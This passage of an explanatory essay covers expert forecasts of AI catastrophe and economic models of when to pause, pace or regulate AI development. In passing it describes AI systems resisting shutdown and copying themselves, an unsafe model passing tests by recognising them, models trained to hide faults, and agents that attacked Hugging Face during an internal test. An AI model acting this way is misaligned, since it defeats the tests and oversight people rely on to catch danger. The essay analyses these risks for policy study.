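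The largest survey of researchers, which the research group AI Impacts conducted in late 2023, asked about a broader outcome. It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5%. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median among those asked was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that wording can affect such figures as much as several years of evidence might.

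In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. He found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and resist shutdown. The least concerned experts tended to know least about such ideas. This could mean that studying the arguments makes people more concerned, or that people who are already concerned are more likely to study them.

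Some people have revised their estimates since the intrusion. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads an AI forecasting group, became several percentage points more optimistic after staff at leading companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. Such evidence about how people would respond to the danger can change the probability of catastrophe even if nobody has learned anything new about the models.

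Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are separate from forecasts of whether it will cause a catastrophe. A forecaster may expect very capable AI within five years and still think it will be safe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Someone whose low estimate of the chance of catastrophe depended on slow progress should now raise it, but the result is little evidence of whether capable systems will be safe.

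### Why the disagreement lasts

Two Bayesians who start from the same prior and share all their evidence must reach the same conclusion. If informed people still disagree after long discussion, they started from different priors, disagree about the likelihood ratios, have not shared all their evidence, or are not updating correctly.

The sceptical and concerned groups from the 2024 study are not necessarily ignoring each other's evidence. Suppose both see a warning sign and agree exactly on its likelihood ratio.

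| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Sceptical group | Concerned group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |

The concerned group's odds are about 208 times the sceptical group's in every row, because both groups multiply their odds by the same number. Reassuring evidence quickly brings their probabilities closer together, while alarming evidence at first moves them further apart. The gap can therefore widen after an incident even if both groups agree completely about what the incident means.

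The sceptics should also expect to remain sceptical. A Bayesian's average future belief equals her present one, so someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% can give herself at most a 1.2% chance of ever reaching 10%. The concerned group's estimates could change more, since someone at 20% should think it quite likely that she will one day be far less worried. Neither group is shown to be right by keeping its view, and the truth may not lie between them.

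Part of the dispute is about timing. Even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). For a broader set of bad outcomes over that period, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the median estimate was 30% in the sceptical group and 40% in the concerned group. Many sceptics may therefore think the danger is real but will develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

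## When waiting to learn pays for AI

If a government lets AI development continue and regulates only once there is evidence of danger, that evidence has to arrive before the harm becomes irreversible. Holding development back removes that deadline but gives up the benefits of AI in the meantime.

### Regulating after the evidence arrives

Suppose that AI development is on a dangerous path. Convincing evidence of this takes ten years to appear on average, irreversible harm takes twenty, and each arrives at a constant rate. The probability that the evidence comes first is:

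(1/10) / (1/10 + 1/20) = 2/3

In one case out of three, the harm becomes irreversible before the government learns of the danger. If it then takes five years to pass and enforce a law, the chance of acting too late rises from 33% to 48%. Faster research can only partly reduce this risk, because even if the evidence arrived today, the five-year delay would leave a 22% chance of acting too late.

A technology can also become irreversible well before it causes a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools. It may be impossible to remove them even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

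### How long a wait can be worthwhile

For a government that holds development back, the question is how many years of benefits the evidence is worth. Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and cause a loss of 1,000 if it is not. The government puts the probability of danger at 5% and discounts the future at 3% a year. Allowing the system at once is worth:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

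Now suppose that evidence will reveal the truth after T years. The government will then allow the system only if it is safe, so it avoids the loss but receives the benefits later:

value of waiting = 95 × e^(−0.03·T)

This falls to 45 after about 25 years, so waiting pays if the evidence takes less time than that.

If the evidence would reveal a dangerous system only half the time, a 2.5% chance of catastrophe remains. The value of waiting starts at 95 − 25, or 70, and falls to 45 after about 15 years. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble later and the benefits are worth less, so waiting is never worthwhile.

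Weak evidence justifies only a short wait. In the previous section's example, 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones pass the inspector's safety test, so its result would justify a wait of less than four years.

How long it makes sense to wait also depends on the government's initial estimate of the probability of danger. At 1%, even perfect evidence justifies a wait of only about three and a half years, but at 8% it justifies a wait of 68 years. Above about 9%, the expected harm of allowing the system at once exceeds the expected benefit, so the government should not allow it without reassuring evidence, however long that takes.

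These figures assume that the world is safe during the wait. But existing AI systems keep running, and less careful developers elsewhere may carry on. Suppose this creates a hazard rate h, which ends when the wait does. With perfect evidence, the value of waiting becomes:

95 × e^(−(0.03+h)·T) − 1,000 × [h/(0.03+h)] × [1 − e^(−(0.03+h)·T)]

The first term is the benefit, reduced by both the delay and the chance that a catastrophe comes first. The second is the expected loss from a catastrophe during the wait. The table shows the longest wait that is still worthwhile.

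| Hazard during the wait | Evidence always detects danger | Evidence detects it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% a year | 16 years | 9 years |
| 0.5% a year | 7 years | 4 years |
| 1% a year | 4 years | 2 years |

Even a small hazard shortens the worthwhile wait a great deal, because the possible loss is ten times the benefit.

The same benefits and losses can be used to compare the two strategies. Suppose again that evidence takes ten years on average, irreversible harm takes twenty, and the law takes five, with no other hazard during the wait. After discounting, letting development continue is worth about 75, and holding it back until the evidence arrives is worth about 73. If irreversible harm took only ten years on average, letting development continue would be worth about 65, and holding it back would be clearly better. (These sums ignore the cost of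 stopping a technology that people already use, and any benefits gained before it stops.)

The comparison also assumes that evidence arrives equally fast whether or not development continues. Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree mainly about this assumption.

### Evidence that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning comes only with time. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, sectors that use it suffer damage in proportion to its capability, and some cannot switch back.

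In the main example, the planner starts with a 20% belief that a disaster will come and, if one is coming, expects it after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers this belief, to about 9% after 18 years and 3% after 40. The planner lets the sectors with the least potential damage switch first and the most dangerous ones last.

If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no sector should switch during roughly the first 18 years.

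Faster improvement delays full adoption even further. If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year, the first sectors switch after about 9 years, but the last ones wait almost 60. The planner waits longer because a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because its benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, so little is lost by waiting. If the damage would be less than what the technology produces, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

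Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax tailored to each sector would correct this. It would also help to have a simpler rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

In this model, the disaster would arrive at the same time even if no sector used the technology, so the planner can hold back completely and still learn from each year without a disaster. This favours waiting. If the activity itself created the hazard, people would learn nothing from disaster-free years after stopping it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that people might learn about the risks from early adoption, and leave that case to future work. Their defence seems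 reasonable for disinformation, which a few users can demonstrate, but less so for dangers that appear only in systems nobody has built.

### Evidence that comes with use

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for cases where regulators learn about harms from real-world use. This kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can react to them. The argument for faster adoption is stronger if people can later reverse it. According to Economic Policy's summary of the work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the precautionary argument is then "turned on its head".

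As the break-even example shows, if all the evidence comes from use, a government that holds the system back learns nothing, so waiting is never worthwhile. Full release is not necessarily the best choice, though, because the government may be able to learn from a small release first.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model such a trial. A developer first releases an AI system to a limited number of users. The regulator then uses what it has learned to decide whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must withdraw it. The chance that the trial produces useful information is:

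(users in the trial / users needed for certainty)^α

where α is a number below 1. If α is 0.5 and certainty requires 10,000 users, a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of being informative, and one with 100 users has a 10% chance. Small trials are therefore good value, since the first few users add more information than later ones.

The regulator needs to control both steps because developers in the model are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. A tax on expected harm would not reliably correct this, because the regulator doesn't know what each developer believes. Requiring a trial and then deciding based on its results achieves the best outcome for society without that knowledge.

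Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about its risks. They now point to Anthropic, which gave only limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thinks the only way to address the risks properly is to "ship product and learn".

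Gradual deployment looks best when the harm from a trial is proportional to its size. In the break-even example, suppose that a trial with 1% of users reveals any danger and causes at most 1% of the loss. The expected harm from the trial is 0.5, so running it immediately is worth about 94.5, compared with 45 for a full release. The trial is also better than waiting for perfect evidence, unless that evidence would arrive within a few months.

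A catastrophe may not be divisible in this way. If a trial of a dangerous system has a 50% chance of causing the whole loss, the trial is worth only 70. Holding the system back would then be better if other research could settle the question within about ten years.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to other people is proportional to the number of users. This assumption fits fraud or political polarisation better than a loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so limiting the number of customers would not have prevented the attack. To make trials safe against this kind of danger, companies would also have to limit what a system can reach during tests.

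### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by doing. In the model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back. Both scaling and the passage of time can provide information. Sometimes learning requires both, for example when a side effect appears only after many people have used a technology for several years.

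The regulator knows no more than the company, and it doesn't know exactly how the company learns or how far the company's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the policy with the best worst-case result across all these possibilities is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. It raises the limit as reassuring evidence arrives. If the evidence is bad, it leaves the limit where it is, which amounts to a pause.

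The company may voluntarily go slower than the limit. In the model, it bears less of the harm than society does, or captures more of the gains, so it is more inclined than society to press ahead. If it holds back anyway, it probably knows something worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society never does worse on average when the company voluntarily slows down, so the regulator only needs to keep it from going too fast.

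They also show that the adaptive limit is the only one of these robust policies that the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters when a company or government promises to take a certain measure if certain evidence appears. For example, it might promise to stop training a more capable model if an existing one can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on such commitments. A sceptic can accept a strict rule because she expects nothing to trigger it, and a worried person can accept continued development because she expects the rule to take effect in time. The restrictions also impose little burden if no danger appears. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration described earlier could name findings that would change their minds.

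But a trigger works only if a test detects the danger early enough. If an unsafe system passes because it recognises the test, the company will continue as planned. The company must also keep its promise when doing so becomes expensive, which is easier if stopping is still the best choice at that point. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result helps with keeping the promise, but not with detecting the danger. They prove what form the best limit takes, but they don't estimate how fast AI development should go. A regulator with poor evidence could follow their rule exactly and still set the limit too high.

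### How much risk is worth accepting

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who knows p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity, and does not learn. The planner chooses between two futures. Without AI that can take over all economic work, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but there is a chance of immediate extinction.

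The largest acceptable chance depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table shows the results for a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%. In the lowest case, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, while in the other two, consumption can raise welfare only up to a ceiling.

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
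|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The text of the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the results table shows 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

In one variant of the model, the hazard rate rises as the economy grows instead of staying constant, and the planner again accepts very little risk if its risk aversion is above 1. The planner doesn't revise its belief about the danger in any of these variants, so the results show how low the estimated risk would have to fall before the wait could end, but not how long anyone should wait for evidence. That threshold was about 9% in the break-even example. A planner with a threshold of 0.28% and an estimate of 5% would not allow the system now, so it loses nothing by holding the system back compared with acting at once.

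The best case for early precaution is that extinction cannot be reversed, very rich people gain little from becoming richer still, and the benefits of AI will probably still be available later. In an open letter of March 2023, more than a thousand researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. There was no discernible pause, as a guest feature in Business and Finance noted.

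The argument for waiting is weaker if waiting creates risks of its own, or if the risk from AI will not fall in the meantime. It also depends on how averse to risk society should be, a value judgement that no test of an AI system can settle. Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion above 1, based on how individuals behave, but they caution that nobody knows whether such figures apply to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

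### Time to make systems safer

A delay can be useful even if nobody learns how dangerous AI is, because researchers may use the time to make it less dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat this as a separate reason to go slowly. In an extension of their model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, for instance through safety research or new laws. They assume the harms are harder to fix once the technology is widely used.

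Suppose that, in the break-even example, the government will learn nothing about whether the system is safe, but research removes a fixed share of the remaining danger each year. A short wait then becomes worthwhile if that share is more than about 2.5%. If it is 10%, the best wait is about nine years, which raises the value of the decision from 45 to about 60. After that wait, the government can allow the system without knowing whether it was dangerous at the start.

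A government needs better tests if it wants time to learn, and effective remedies if it wants time to make systems safer. The same research may provide both, since a method that shows what a model is aiming at could help people detect a harmful aim and remove it. But tests can also improve without remedies, and remedies without tests. If a company trains a model to hide its faults, its test results may look better even though it has made neither kind of progress.

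### Pacing and the productivity of safety research

Pacing means slowing AI development for a limited time without stopping it indefinitely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) summarises his argument that slowing the growth of capabilities could give safety research and testing another year or two, and that this time would be more useful now than a few years ago because today's models make safety research far more productive.

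Gan, a different economist from Gans, also draws on proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. One proposal would cap each leading company's monthly chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for example at 1%. The group estimates that if the leading companies stopped, their closest foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. A government might therefore promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year.

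Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable models and researching safety. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control over AI, and its monthly hazard is:

(danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.7 in S halves the hazard. The danger of running a model accumulates while people run it. The danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. The regulator doesn't know how fast research adds to S.

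Gan's scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, companies need another 18 months to build one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The ceiling on danger is about 5% a month for the three leading companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final model alone would be 57 times that ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times to reach the ceiling.

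At Gan's central estimate of productivity, this takes at least 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety research. The companies have 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, no policy allows both promises to be kept.

Gan then describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the central estimate. The companies use all their computing power for safety research in the first year, then develop their models along the original path, a year late. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so they need only an eighth of it to develop more capable models, instead of the half they would originally have needed. The rest goes to safety research.

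At the 69% level, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. At the central estimate of productivity, it leaves a 2% chance, versus 75% at full speed. Comparing 8% with 75% therefore understates the policy's effect in the model.

This protection leaves customers without service for 30 months, and they lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. If the regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than the central estimate, seven and a half months of it at the start would be enough. Customers would then lose about 4%, and the remaining risk would be 8%. Evidence about how well safety research works could therefore greatly reduce what customers lose, even if people learned nothing more about the original danger.

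Gan says that his numbers are judgements rather than estimates. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project, which also judged that close supervision would lower it to about 40%. Gan treats that supervision as a one-year pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk that much. Nobody has measured this productivity. Other forecasts are far lower, including the 5% and 10% medians in the surveys of AI researchers. The policies need the same productivity when the starting risk is lower, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

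A monthly ceiling on the hazard can also still allow a high cumulative risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The risk in his simulations is much lower because the hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time.

### When a later pause is better

During a pause, companies stop building stronger models, but people continue to use the existing ones. An extra month of pause therefore has both a benefit and a cost:

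value of a month = safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − monthly hazard of current models

At the start of Gan's scenario, with the usual 5% of computing power going to safety research, a month of pause adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge. The total hazard ahead is 1.386, and running the current model adds about 0.002 a month. The pause therefore removes about 0.117 of the hazard, or more than 8% of the total. After about 16 months of development, another month of pause would do more harm than good, because the current models would already be dangerous and little development would be left to make safer.

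This favours an early pause, but it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results still apply to later models. The next table shows what happens without those assumptions. In each case, the companies pause for a year and move their capability researchers' computing power to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Risk left by pausing at once | Risk left by pausing in the best month |
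|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

A later pause is noticeably better than an immediate one only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early results also go out of date. Even then, the gain is three percentage points. In every case, pausing immediately is much better than not pausing, so a regulator that cannot tell which case it is in loses little by starting early.

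In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also gives a reason to wait before pausing, according to Gan. In his model, safety research can become more productive as AI improves, so a later pause may be worth more. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now in the paper. Delay has an extra downside for them, because some will die before the benefits arrive. In the break-even example, adding the world's death rate of a little under 1% a year to the discount rate would shorten the longest worthwhile wait from 25 years to about 20.

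Gan's model also supports some objections to pacing. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because people spend longer running each dangerous model. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and safety research. In Gan's scenario, that rule raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if the research is useless. Another proposal, which would make companies do their research with older models, raises it by about 17 points.

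Critics also worry that chips will accumulate during a pause and make development dangerously fast when it resumes, a concern that Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both mention. In Gan's scenario, however, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if researchers learn nothing, because the extra chips let companies pass through the dangerous stages more quickly. This result depends on his assumption that a faster advance is no more dangerous overall than a slow one. If companies make more mistakes when they hurry, a pause could increase the risk.

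Enforcement is also difficult because a regulator can observe how much computing power a company uses, but can less easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Gan assumes that companies follow the rules and does not model how rivals would respond to the delay.

Gans's argument also applies partly to pacing. During a pause on stronger models, people can still learn about the ones already in use. This is part of why Gan assumes that half of the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power. But people can't observe the stronger models during the pause. If the most serious dangers appear only in those models, researchers will have to spend the pause preparing for problems they have not yet seen.
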